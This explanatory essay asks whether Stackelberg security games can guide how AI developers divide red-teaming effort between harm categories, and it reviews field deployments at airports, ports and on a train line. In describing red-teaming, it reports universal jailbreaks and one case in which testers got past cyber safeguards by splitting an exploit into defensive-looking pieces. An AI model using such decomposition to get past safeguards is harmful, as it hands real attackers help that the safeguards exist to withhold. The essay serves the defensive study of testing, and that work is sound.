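# Dividing red-teaming effort across AI harm categories: what security games can and cannot tell a developer

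## What is divided when an AI developer divides its red-teaming effort?

Red teaming means testing an AI system by trying to make it do harm, so that its developer can fix the weaknesses before other people exploit them. The name comes from American military planning in the 1960s, when a "red team" stood in for the Soviet Union and a "blue team" for the United States. Computer security specialists then adopted the idea, and since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the companies that build large AI models have made it a central part of their safety testing.

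A model that can write software and explain virology is useful to a ransomware gang, a would-be bioterrorist and a seller of fake investments. A developer has to look for the weaknesses each of them could exploit, but its testers, computers and time are limited, so more effort on one kind of misuse leaves less for the others. Airports, ports and railways have a similar problem. Since 2007, some of them have scheduled patrols using security games, which are mathematical models of a defender who divides limited protection among targets while an attacker chooses where to strike. Whether these models can also guide an AI developer depends first on what the developer has to divide.

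### Categories, safeguards and jailbreaks

A harm category is a class of misuse that a developer tests for separately, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or fraud. Developers draw these lines themselves, and not always where an outsider would. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has published a list of the uses that its cybersecurity filters should catch. The list includes phishing messages that deliver malware but not scams that rely on persuasion alone, which other filters may or may not cover. Two fraudsters with the same victim can therefore fall into different categories, which may receive different amounts of testing.

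A safeguard is anything that stops a model from helping with misuse. Developers use several together. They train the model to refuse, run classifiers (separate AI systems that read a conversation and can block it), monitor usage afterwards and ban accounts. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have prevented. Some jailbreaks work on only a single request, but a universal jailbreak works across many requests or categories. Universal jailbreaks complicate any division of effort because an hour spent attacking the cyber safeguards may turn up one that also gets past the biology safeguards, whereas a patrol at one airport terminal does little to protect the next.

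### Four scarce things

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and three public events to describe how most exercises run. Organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to elicit bad behaviour, and analyse the evidence to fix the model and test later ones. These steps use expert hours, computing power, time before release and the labour of the engineers who fix the model.

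Expert hours are the hardest resource to move between harm categories. A virologist can judge whether a model's laboratory protocol would work but usually can't judge a browser exploit, so moving that person to the cyber team when priorities shift would rarely help. Computing power is easy to move, because the same chips can run an automated attacker against any category for which someone has written the tasks. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours, measured in Nvidia A100 equivalents, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks.

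A developer can gain time by delaying a model, at a commercial cost. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the model GPT-6 Astra, says the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened and tested protections against cyber misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model.

The effort being divided also includes engineers' time, which is easy to overlook. Engineers have to reproduce each reported jailbreak, change a safeguard and check that the change holds. OpenAI also re-tests new models against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, so each jailbreak found adds to the later workload. If testers find jailbreaks faster than engineers can fix them, more testing adds little protection.

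Dividing red-teaming effort is therefore more complicated than splitting a sum of money, because the developer is dividing several resources at once and can move only some of them from one harm category to another.

### Where the effort goes now

The most detailed public account is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A system card reports a developer's tests of a new model. Fable and Mythos are the same model. Fable is the public version and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, which are relaxed in Mythos for vetted organisations.

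The scarcest experts work on chemical and biological weapons. Specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical and biological defence worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its uplift, the extra ability to do harm that a person gains from an AI system over other available means. On a scale from 0 to 4, the biologists' median rating was 2, the level at which the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists put the model on a par with a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. In another exercise, five PhD-level biologists, paired with experts in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence of crops against an engineered pathogen, a harmless task that stood in for a harmful one. In the next card, from November, Anthropic reports two 16-hour scenarios with 16 participants each (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

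Most participants in the September exercises used a version of the model without its trained refusals. Their work therefore provides evidence about how much damage a jailbreak could do in biology, but little about how hard such a jailbreak would be to find. Measuring that difficulty requires different testers.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic hired three outside groups to attack its safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 manual and automated prompts. Gray Swan used a trained attacker model on 24 files of vulnerable code and on 200 questions. None of the three got a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Anthropic also runs its own attacker, a language model that simulates a human red teamer. It can make up to 400 calls to the target, is told when a safeguard has blocked it, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach.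 For the earlier Fable 5, SC Media reported a public bug bounty, in which outsiders look for flaws, with about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours.

Automated tests cover a much wider set of harms, from illegal drugs to violent extremism and influence operations. Anthropic sends single prompts in seven languages across 16 policy areas. For longer conversations, its policy experts write a persona with goals and tactics, and a Claude model plays it. The suite on influence operations has 16 such scenarios, each used to generate ten conversations. The experts read transcripts afterwards, so even these automated tests need human time and judgment.

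OpenAI's division looks broadly similar. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, written by attacker models and covering biology, violence and cybersecurity. Half of the prompts in each area came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, to check whether the model's resistance carries over to unfamiliar attacks. In another test, an attacker gets *n* attempts and adapts to the model's answers, and the model passes only if it withstands all *n*. For a broader range of harms, OpenAI relies on benchmarks it builds from difficult real conversations. It also mentions fraud among the requests it uses to test the model as an agent that carries out tasks with software tools.

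Both companies explain their priorities mainly by what the model can do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, sets capability thresholds, and much of the expensive testing is meant to determine whether a model has crossed one. Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials and other costly tests for models that don't push the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change the assessment. This is sensible, and it is the closest these documents come to an allocation rule. OpenAI put extra work into cyber safeguards for Astra after judging that the model met the "Critical" threshold in its framework, which means the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI based the design of its safeguards on threat modelling in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *Introducing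 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) names the same two areas for the strong safeguards on the company's newest public model.

A developer can use a threshold to identify a category that deserves serious attention, but not to decide how many more hours of red-teaming biology should get than fraud, or when to stop. Mowshowitz mostly agrees with Anthropic's conclusions, but he calls the marginal threshold decisions "a function of vibes" and asks what higher score would have crossed the next biology threshold.

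People outside the companies also can't work out from the published figures what share of the effort went to biology, cyberattacks or fraud. Trajectory Labs' effort is reported in hours, 10a Labs' in prompts and the biology exercises' in participants, so the figures can't be added together. OpenAI gives its 700,000 GPU hours as one total, not divided by category. For the 16 policy areas, Anthropic's headline figures are pass rates, which don't measure the labour behind them. For example, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67% of harmful prompts without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds).

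### The missing criteria

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues compared six red-teaming exercises, including tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Claude. They found no consensus on scope, structure or criteria for success, and argued that treating red teaming as a catch-all answer to regulators' worries "verges on security theater".

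Their evidence on drift is the most relevant to allocation. Crowdworkers with a broad brief and little time kept probing the same risk area because harmful output was easy to get there, and areas that take more skill to attack could go untested. Handpicked experts chose different risks and explored them in more detail. The choice of testers therefore partly determines how effort is allocated, even before the developer sets priorities.

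Practice varied between companies too. Microsoft used early rounds of testing on Bing Chat to pick risk areas for later rounds, while DeepMind's researchers had language models carry out the attacks. Those cases are at least two years old, so they are poor evidence of how Microsoft and Google DeepMind divide their effort in 2026.

Feffer and colleagues listed questions for organisers to answer, including why the team prioritised one vulnerability over others and how much time, computing power, money and expert access the exercise used. A developer that published both answers for every harm category would have fully disclosed its allocation. The 2026 system cards partly answer the question about resources by naming outside testers and giving some counts of hours and prompts.

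Anthropic has also drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, from 0 to 4, in which each step is several times more serious than the last. Assessors score a jailbreak on four things: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many distinct tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could get hold of it. The sum sets a minimum rating, which assessors may raise but not lower. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 whatever its other features. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw at that time, before any other tool could find it, would have been serious, but today it would score 0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

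OpenAI says it is also working with industry partners on a common rating system. Such ratings help a developer decide which cyber jailbreak to fix first. Anthropic's draft gives no way to weigh a grade-3 jailbreak in cybersecurity against a comparable one in biology, which a rule for dividing effort between the two fields would need.

### Players, payoffs and hazards

Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which each party's outcome depends on what the others do. The parties are called players. A strategy is a player's plan of action, and a payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is for that player.

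A guard can watch one of two doors, and a thief tries one of them. The room behind the front door holds goods worth 3, and the room behind the side door holds goods worth 1. A thief who meets the guard gets nothing. The guard's employer loses whatever the thief gains, which makes this a zero-sum game. The thief's gains are as follows.

| | Thief tries the front | Thief tries the side |
|---|---|---|
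| Guard watches the front | 0 | 1 |
| Guard watches the side | 3 | 0 |

A player's best response is the strategy with the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If the guard always watches the front door, the thief's best response is to use the side door. The guard's best response to that is to watch the side, but then the thief does better at the front, and so on without end. The guard can avoid this cycle with a mixed strategy, a choice made at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose the guard watches the front with probability *p*. The thief can then expect 3(1 − *p*) at the front door and *p* at the side door. Both equal 3/4 when *p* = 3/4. With any other *p*, one of the doors is worth more than 3/4 to the thief, so *p* = 3/4 is the guard's best choice.

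An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others. In this equilibrium, the thief tries the front door only a quarter of the time. The guard then loses 3/4 on average wherever the guard stands, and so has no reason to change. The thief mostly goes for the poorer room because the guard is mostly at the richer one.

Suppose the threat is instead a fire that is equally likely to start behind either door, and the guard can put it out only at the door under watch. A guard who always stands at the front loses 1 half of the time, or 0.5 on average. The random plan loses 0.75 on average because it sometimes sends the guard to the less valuable room for no benefit. Against a thief who has learned the guard's habits, the random plan is better, because it still loses 0.75 on average, while always standing at the front loses 1.

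Unlike a fire, some people who misuse AI plainly have a best response to a developer's safeguards. Trajectory Labs' testers played the part of such a misuser. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked requests that stated the objective, but the testers got further by splitting the task into pieces that looked defensive or educational, and in four sessions they completed an exploit with the help of a second, less capable model. SecurityWeek quotes Anthropic as expecting real adversaries, such as those who could profit from cyberattacks, to be motivated to get round its safeguards. A developer can divide its testing according to the record of past misuse if the threats it faces do not respond to safeguards, but against opponents like these, the record may go out of date each time a safeguard improves.

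## How does a security game turn limited resources into an allocation?

A security game is the guard-and-thief problem with more doors, more guards and a fixed order of play. The defender, called the leader, chooses a plan for protecting a set of targets. The attacker, called the follower, learns the plan and then picks a target. Economists call any game with this order a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in the 1930s studied markets in which one firm moves before its rival. Because the plan is a mixed strategy, the attacker learns the odds of meeting a guard at each target, but not where the guards will be on a given day.

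### Targets, resources and four payoffs

Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games*, set out a compact form of the model that later work has largely kept. It starts with a list of targets, such as airport terminals or flights. The defender has a smaller number of identical resources, such as dog teams or air marshals, and each can protect one target at a time. Every target has four payoffs, because each side gets one amount if the attack meets protection and another if it doesn't. Their example target has these values:

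| | Covered | Uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | 5 | −20 |
| Attacker | −10 | 30 |

The coverage of a target, written *c*, is the probability that a resource is protecting it when the attack comes. Each side's expected payoff from an attack on target *t* is the average of the two outcomes, weighted by coverage:

U(t) = c · U_covered(t) + (1 − c) · U_uncovered(t)

With *c* = 0.5, an attack on the example target has an expected payoff of 10 for the attacker and −7.5 for the defender. Raising *c* to 0.75 lowers the attacker's expected payoff to 0 and raises the defender's to −1.25.

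The payoffs can take any values, as long as protection helps the defender and hurts the attacker. The defender's loss equalled the attacker's gain in the example of the guard and the thief, but it need not. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) draws on earlier work on counter-terrorism to explain that an attacker may also care about the cost of mounting an attack or its propaganda value, which may matter little to the defender.

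The coverage probabilities of all the targets can add up to no more than the number of resources, and this single constraint represents scarcity. Ten resources can protect 100 targets in about 17 trillion combinations, and a method that lists them all soon runs out of memory. Representing the problem by coverage instead requires only 100 coverage probabilities and 400 payoffs.

### Why the defender gains by going first

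Revealing a plan to an opponent can benefit the player who reveals it. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) uses a small game to show why. ARMOR is the system that schedules checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport. In the game, the leader picks a row and the follower picks a column. Each cell gives the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

| | C | D |
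|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both players choose at the same time, the leader plays A, because its payoff is one higher than B's whichever column the follower picks. The follower can work this out and plays C, so the leader gets 2.

If the leader commits to B, the follower's best response is D, which gives the follower 2 instead of 0, and the leader gets 3. B is still the worse row against either column, but committing to it changes which column the follower picks. The leader does even better by committing to a coin toss between A and B. The follower then expects 0.5 from C and 1 from D, so still plays D, and the leader averages 3.5.

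Pita and colleagues stop at a leader payoff of 3.5, but the leader can get slightly more. If the leader plays A with probability *p*, C is worth *p* to the follower and D is worth 2(1 − *p*), so the follower prefers D when *p* is below 2/3. The leader's payoff when the follower plays D is 3 + *p*, so the leader wants *p* as high as possible while the follower still plays D. At *p* = 0.66, the leader gets 3.66. At exactly 2/3, the follower is indifferent, and the leader gets 3.67 if the follower plays D but only 1.67 if the follower plays C.

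Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy always does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the simultaneous game, provided the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. As Korzhyk and colleagues explain, the leader could commit to its strategy from that equilibrium, and the follower's best responses would be the same.

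However, commitment gives the leader no advantage in a zero-sum game, such as the guard's against the thief. Committing to a single fixed action can even guarantee a loss, as in rock-paper-scissors. The leader also has to keep to the plan. Once the follower has settled on D, the leader would earn 4 by playing A every time, but a follower who expected that would go back to C.

### The strong Stackelberg equilibrium

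The standard solution of a security game is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The attacker responds to each possible plan by choosing the target that gives it the highest expected payoff. If several targets tie, the attacker chooses the one that is best for the defender. The defender picks the plan that gives it the best result, given those responses.

A weak Stackelberg equilibrium makes the opposite, seemingly more cautious assumption that the attacker breaks ties by choosing the target that is worst for the defender. Such an equilibrium may not exist. In Pita and colleagues' game, if the follower breaks ties against the leader, the leader's payoff rises as *p* approaches 2/3 from below but drops to 1.67 at 2/3, so no value of *p* is best. If the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, *p* = 2/3 is best.

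Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011), in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, describe the usual way to compute the strong equilibrium. The defender doesn't know which target the attacker will choose, but can go through the possibilities one at a time. For each target *t*, the defender solves this problem:

- maximise the defender's expected payoff from an attack on *t*;
- keep the attacker's expected payoff at *t* at least as high as at every other target;
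- keep each coverage probability between 0 and 1, and their sum within the number of resources.

Each of these problems is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. For some targets, no coverage satisfies the conditions, because the attacker would always prefer another target. The defender then chooses the remaining solution with the highest payoff.

The ARMOR game has only two columns, so the method takes two steps, one for each column. The follower's best response is C when *p* is at least 2/3, and in that range the leader does best with *p* = 1, for a payoff of 2. When *p* is at most 2/3, D is the best response, and the leader's highest payoff is 3.67, at *p* = 2/3. The leader chooses this second solution because its payoff is higher.

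### Four targets and two guards

*Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, gives an example with four targets and two resources. It reports the equilibrium coverage as 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.66 (0.33 and 0.66 are 1/3 and 2/3). The last two columns below follow from the formula for expected payoff.

| Target | Defender: covered / uncovered | Attacker: covered / uncovered | Coverage | Attacker expects | Defender expects |
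|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 / −1 | −1 / 1 | 1/2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −1 / −2 | −4 / 2 | 1/3 | 0 | −1.67 |
| 3 | 0 / −3 | −4 / 4 | 1/2 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 4 | −2 / −10 | −5 / 10 | 2/3 | 0 | −4.67 |

At target 4, for example, the attacker expects a payoff of 2/3 × (−5) + 1/3 × 10 = 0, and the defender expects 2/3 × (−2) + 1/3 × (−10) = −4.67. The attacker's expected payoff is 0 at every target. In the equilibrium, the attacker hits target 1 and the defender loses 0.5.

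Simpler plans do worse. If the defender always guards targets 3 and 4, the attacker chooses target 2 and the defender loses 2. If the defender covers every target half the time, target 4 is worth 2.5 to the attacker, and the defender loses 6.

Kiekintveld and colleagues devised a faster method for games of this kind, called ORIGAMI, which covers the most attractive targets first. With no guards, target 4 is worth the most to the attacker, at 10. The defender uses 0.4 of a guard to lower that to 4, the same as target 3. The defender then covers targets 3 and 4 until both are worth 2, like target 2, and covers those three until each is worth 1, like target 1. This takes 1.14 guards in total. The defender spreads the remaining 0.86 so that all four targets stay equal, which lowers the attacker's payoff to 0.

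Target 1 is the least valuable to the attacker, and its loss harms the defender least, yet it gets as much coverage as target 3 and more than target 2. This is because an attacker caught at target 1 loses only 1, so it takes a lot of coverage to make an attack there unattractive.

This procedure does not use the defender's own payoffs, which determine only which of the tied targets the attacker is assumed to hit. If the defender's loss from an unprotected attack on target 4 were 1,000 instead of 10, the equilibrium coverage would be the same. This is awkward for an AI developer, who tests biology so heavily mainly because of the damage an attack could do, not the attacker's reward.

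To carry out the plan, the defender has to turn coverage into daily guard assignments. One way is to roll a die each day. On a 1 or 2 the guards go to targets 1 and 3, on a 3 or 4 to targets 2 and 4, on a 5 to targets 1 and 4, and on a 6 to targets 3 and 4. Kiekintveld and colleagues proved that a schedule like this exists for any coverage within the budget, provided every resource can go to every target.

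### When the attacker is indifferent

The four linear programs for this example all return the same coverage. They differ only in which target the attacker hits, and therefore in the defender's payoff, which ranges from −0.5 on target 1 to −4.67 on target 4. The defender gets −0.5 in the strong equilibrium because an attacker with four equally good targets chooses the one that is best for the defender.

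Ties like this are normal in security games. Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018) explain in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* that an efficient plan puts neither too much nor too little coverage on any target, which usually leaves the attacker indifferent between several targets.

The standard defence of the friendly assumption is that the defender can break the tie with almost no extra loss. Lowering the coverage of target 1 from 0.5 to 0.49 makes it worth 0.02 to the attacker, while the other targets remain worth 0. The attacker now strictly prefers target 1, and the defender loses 0.51 instead of 0.5. A smaller change would add even less to the loss. On this view, the assumption is only a convenience that gives the problem an exact solution.

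That is sound for an attacker who calculates perfectly and uses the payoffs the defender assumed. But if the attacker values an unprotected target 4 at 10.1 instead of 10, attacking it is worth 0.033 to the attacker, compared with 0.02 for target 1. The attacker therefore chooses target 4, and the defender loses 4.67. A 1% error in one payoff makes the defender's loss about nine times as large.

A more cautious defender could keep one guard at target 4 permanently and divide the other among targets 1, 2 and 3, with coverage of 0.29, 0.26 and 0.45. The attacker's expected payoff would then be 0.42 at each of those three targets and −5 at target 4. If the attacker still broke ties in the defender's favor, the defender's expected loss would be 0.71 instead of 0.5, but it could no longer exceed 2, whichever target the attacker chose. This looks like the better plan unless the defender knows the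 attacker's payoffs very precisely.

Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, proved that such fragility is common. In almost every two-player game with freely drawn payoffs, the leader has only one optimal commitment, and if that commitment is a mixed strategy, the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. Zero-sum games are an exception, because options that tie for the follower also tie for the leader. The theorem doesn't strictly cover security games, because their payoffs follow a more rigid pattern than freely drawn ones, but the four-target example is fragile in the same way.

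*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) develops a more pessimistic solution, in which the follower may choose any response close enough to the best, and the leader plans for the most harmful of these. Bulinski and colleagues recommend considering such methods but warn that they don't scale to large games.

The standard defence can also fail against an attacker who calculates perfectly, if a single resource has to cover several targets together. An air marshal, for instance, must cover both an outbound flight and a return flight. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, a single guard can watch either targets 1, 2 and 3 together or target 4 alone. The attacker gains 1, 2 or 3 from a successful attack on target 1, 2 or 3 respectively, and loses the same amount if the attack fails. If the guard spends half the time on the group, attacking any target in it is worth 0 to the attacker on average,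 and attacking target 4 is worth −2.

The defender would gain 100 by catching an attack on target 2 and lose nothing by missing one. In the strong equilibrium, the attacker therefore chooses target 2 and the defender expects 50. But the defender cannot make the attacker prefer target 2 by changing the guard's hours. If the guard spends slightly less time on the group, the attacker prefers target 3, and if the guard spends slightly more, the attacker prefers target 1. The defender gets about 0 in both cases. If the guard instead spends slightly more than 9/14 of the time on the group, the attacker chooses target 4 and the defender gets about 8.8. Guo and colleagues call this solution an inducible Stackelberg equilibrium, meaning the best one a defender can actually bring about.

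They also tested random games with 400 to 800 targets and three or five guards on fixed schedules. In 18% to 38% of these games, depending on the setting, the defender's payoff in the strong equilibrium was higher than the plan could guarantee. In 4% to 14%, another plan would have guaranteed the defender more. When guards can skip any target on their route, the standard argument for the strong equilibrium holds again, as long as the target the attacker is meant to choose has some coverage to remove.

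### What the model takes for granted

The basic model assumes that the attacker knows the coverage and always picks the best available target. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that the defender also needs more knowledge than the attacker, because the defender has to know the attacker's payoffs to compute the plan, while the attacker only has to observe the plan. Researchers have relaxed these assumptions about behaviour and knowledge, for instance by allowing for attackers who make mistakes or come in several types. The assumptions below concern the structure of the game.

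- The defender can list all the targets in advance. This is easy for airport terminals and harder for computer systems. Sinha and colleagues note that in cybersecurity a complete list of possible actions is often out of reach, which leaves room for attacks that nobody had foreseen. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, apply the model to the testing of AI systems, with domains such as coding, medicine and law as the targets. They say it is unclear how to represent weaknesses in tasks that combine several steps or tools.
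- The attacker strikes once, at one target. Korzhyk and colleagues found that several convenient properties of security games disappear when the attacker can hit more than one target at a time.
- Payoffs depend only on which target the attacker hits and whether a resource is covering it. What the defender was protecting elsewhere makes no difference. This is what allows the compact form to describe each target with just four numbers.
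- A target either has protection at the moment of attack or has none. Sending a second guard to a target that already has one adds nothing.
- Guarding one target does nothing for the others. Fixed schedules loosen this by letting a resource cover a known group of targets, and some researchers have modelled guards who protect everything within a certain radius. In the basic model, though, each unit of coverage belongs to one target, which is a poor fit for universal jailbreaks.

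## Where have security games been deployed, and did they work?

Police officers, air marshals, Coast Guard crews and park rangers have worked from schedules based on security games. Most of the software came from one research group, which the computer scientist Milind Tambe led at the University of Southern California and later at Harvard.

Such a system can be said to work if it produces better schedules than people did, or if it leads to fewer attacks. Schedules are easy to inspect, but deterrence is much harder to measure because an evaluator would have to know how many attacks the patrols prevented. Taylor and colleagues (2010), writing about ARMOR, call this "a generally unmeasurable counterfactual". Arrest counts are also hard to interpret, because they should fall if patrols frighten offenders away and rise if patrols surprise them. A rise in arrests may therefore indicate better detection,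 but it is poor evidence of deterrence.

### Airport roads and international flights

The Los Angeles airport police began using ARMOR to place road checkpoints in August 2007 and dog patrols that November. The targets were the roads into the airport for the checkpoints and the terminals for the dogs. According to *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020), a review of the group's work that Tambe co-wrote, the payoffs reflected how many people an attack could kill and came from long consultation with airport safety experts. The researchers also had passenger data by hour and area of the airport. Officers could overrule the schedule when they had specific intelligence, and the software warned them if a change moved the schedule far from the computed probabilities.

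Pita and colleagues tested the dog schedules by simulation. On a sample Friday, six dog teams assigned to terminals with equal odds gave the police an expected payoff of −1.47, while three teams on ARMOR's schedule gave 1.37. The simulated attackers had the payoffs assumed in ARMOR's model and chose targets as predicted by the model, so whether the police could halve the cost of patrols this way depends on those assumptions. With equal numbers of teams, ARMOR's schedule could not have scored lower than the equal-odds one, because it is by construction the best schedule under the same assumptions.

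Before ARMOR, the police alternated checkpoints rather than choosing them with equal odds. A checkpoint open one day would be closed the next, a pattern that an observer could learn within days. ARMOR broke that pattern and varied how often each checkpoint was used. During the same shift in two different weeks, one checkpoint's share of the deployments rose from about 5% to 24%, and another's rose from zero to 14%. The software also relieved officers of writing schedules. A much simpler randomiser would have delivered some of these improvements.

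Perrault and colleagues report that gun and drug seizures rose significantly after ARMOR arrived. Pita and colleagues mention several arrests, typically of people trying to drive weapons into the airport, but caution that ARMOR's schedule was not necessarily responsible, because the deployment was not a controlled experiment.

IRIS (Intelligent Randomization in Scheduling) followed in 2009. It assigns the Federal Air Marshal Service's limited number of armed marshals to international flights. The scheduling is harder than at the airport because marshals fly round trips. Perrault and colleagues say that the Transportation Security Administration, the marshals' parent agency, evaluated IRIS independently and found it useful, but they give no figures from that evaluation.

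### Boat patrols in Boston

The Coast Guard has more to protect in most ports than its boats can cover. Defense Media Network's *The Port Resiliency for Operational/Tactical Enforcement to Combat Terrorism Model*, a 2012 article with a Coast Guard official among its authors, says a port usually has less than a handful of patrol craft. PROTECT, the system named in the title, began scheduling patrols in Boston in April 2011.

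*PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012) describes a game whose designers first treated every piece of critical infrastructure as a separate stop. This required travel times for hundreds of pairs of targets, and the Coast Guard saw it as micromanaging the crews, so the designers grouped nearby targets into nine patrol areas. A schedule gives the starting time, the areas to visit and the activity at each one, with longer activities counted as more effective. A contracted firm of risk analysts supplied the payoffs, based on economic damage, injuries and deaths. The designers treated the game as zero-sum for simplicity. Unlike ARMOR's designers, they allowed for attackers who don't always choose the best target.

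The Coast Guard let An and colleagues publish its patrol records from before and after PROTECT was introduced. Before PROTECT, visits peaked on one day of the week and dropped on another, and a valuable area might get more visits than its neighbours one day and fewer the next. Afterwards, the weekly dip disappeared, and the more valuable areas received more visits throughout the week. An and colleagues blurred the vertical scale for security reasons, so readers can see that the pattern changed but not by how much. Defense Media Network reports that crews exceeded every requirement for the number of visits without extra boat hours.

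Random schedules can look wrong to the people who use them. Coast Guard staff noticed that no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. during a 60-day test and asked whether the program was faulty. With 60 patrols and 24 equally likely starting hours, about two of those hours should go unused by chance.

The Coast Guard used its own red team, the Adversarial Perspective Team, to judge how the patrols looked to an attacker. Its members played attackers with ties to al-Qaeda or its affiliates, taking into account these attackers' aims, skills, resources and culture. They assessed the port before and after PROTECT and concluded that deterrence had improved, though An and colleagues report no scores.

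This is closer to a test of deterrence than a count of boat visits is, but it is still the opinion of people acting as terrorists. The team was also involved in the project it assessed. Its advice helped persuade the designers to drop the assumption of a perfectly rational attacker, and it gave the boat crews better guidance on how to patrol. An and colleagues credit both the schedule and the guidance for the improvement in patrols, so the evidence doesn't show how much each contributed.

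The same problem affects the reports of illegal activity. Boston had no documented reports before PROTECT and several afterwards, with no additional boats. The crews may have patrolled better places, known better what to look for, or simply written more down.

In Boston, a red team judged the allocation that the game produced. An AI developer would instead use the game to allocate the red team. The main evidence of whether the plan was good would then be the testers' findings, which would themselves depend on the plan.

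### Three weeks on the Blue Line

A train line is a good place to test a patrol schedule because fare evaders are far more common than terrorists. The group's first system for the Los Angeles Metro, TRUSTS, scheduled fare-inspection patrols for the county sheriff's department. Officers often could not complete these patrols because a late train or a medical emergency would put them behind, making the rest of the schedule unworkable.

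Its successor, the Multi-Operation Patrol Scheduling System (MOPSS), uses a separate game for each of fare evasion, terrorism and crime (Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues, 2014, *Security Games in the Field*). For fare patrols, it computes what officers should do next for every place and time. Officers who fall behind press a button on a phone and get a new schedule that starts from their current location. The payoffs were unusually easy to find because the fare and the penalty for evading it are fixed. Ridership records supplied the number of passengers on each route.

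The researchers tested MOPSS on the Blue Line, which has 22 stations, on 21 weekdays in July and August 2013. Each day, two officers patrolled for up to two hours. They followed game-based schedules on 11 days, for 855 minutes in total, and uniform random schedules, in which every available action at each point was equally likely, on the other 10 days, for 765 minutes. Nobody told the officers which kind of schedule they had.

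| Average per 30 minutes | Game-based schedule | Uniform random schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked | 96.77 | 60.85 |
| Captures | 15.52 | 9.55 |
| Of which warnings | 10.42 | 6.48 |
| Of which citations | 5.03 | 3.07 |

Captures also include two arrests, which ended one game-based patrol after ten minutes. The differences in all four rows were statistically significant. Delle Fave and colleagues treated each half-hour segment as an independent sample, reasoning that officers never checked the same rider twice. But segments from one patrol share the same officers and day, so the 50 or so segments probably provide less information than that many independent samples would.

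Officers could leave an unpromising spot, choose a better one and continue from there. They did so on eight of the ten days with random schedules and on none of the days with game-based ones. The game-based schedules therefore beat random schedules that officers had corrected using their own judgement, although the officers may have lost some time with each move.

This is the strongest field test of a security game described here. It involved real offenders and a comparison schedule, and officers didn't know which schedule they were using. The table suggests that the game-based schedules produced 63% more captures mainly because officers checked 59% more people. Officers caught about 16% of the passengers they checked under either schedule. The game-based schedules sent them to busier trains and stations, but not to places where a larger share of riders had no ticket.

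Delle Fave and colleagues acknowledge that they had no time to test a fixed patrol of the most crowded stations, which might have caught as many evaders or more. They argue that regular passengers would eventually learn where the officers stood and avoid them. This is plausible, and it is one reason the sheriff's department wanted random patrols, but the experiment was too short to show it.

For the same reason, the experiment did not test the central idea of a Stackelberg game, that the attacker learns the defender's odds and responds. The paper acknowledges that riders could not have worked out the odds from a couple of hours of patrols a day over three weeks. It instead describes the experiment as a test of a maximin strategy, which gives the defender the best guaranteed result whatever the attacker does. In a zero-sum game like this one, the maximin strategy and the Stackelberg commitment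 are the same. But the guarantee matters only against opponents who adapt, and these riders had little chance to. Against a threat that doesn't react, such as the fire in the earlier example, a random plan can do worse than a fixed one.

The study's counter-terrorism exercise had no real adversaries. About 80 security personnel in 14 teams protected ten stations, modeled as 32 targets, one for each level of each station. The sheriff's experts helped set the payoffs using passenger numbers and the economic cost of losing a station. The teams followed a schedule made by human planners in the morning and one from MOPSS in the afternoon. Security experts at each station, who didn't know which schedule was in use, rated 11 statements about security every half-hour.

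MOPSS scored higher on all 11 statements, but the difference was statistically significant for only four. The two schedules had the same number of individual and joint patrols, but MOPSS assigned the most effective teams to the most important stations and specified which level each team should cover. The human planners let the teams choose their levels, and the teams patrolled the same ones. Planners with more time could have fixed both problems without game theory, although their schedule had already taken a full day to write. The comparison is also weak evidence because it covered only one day and used the two schedules in a fixed order.

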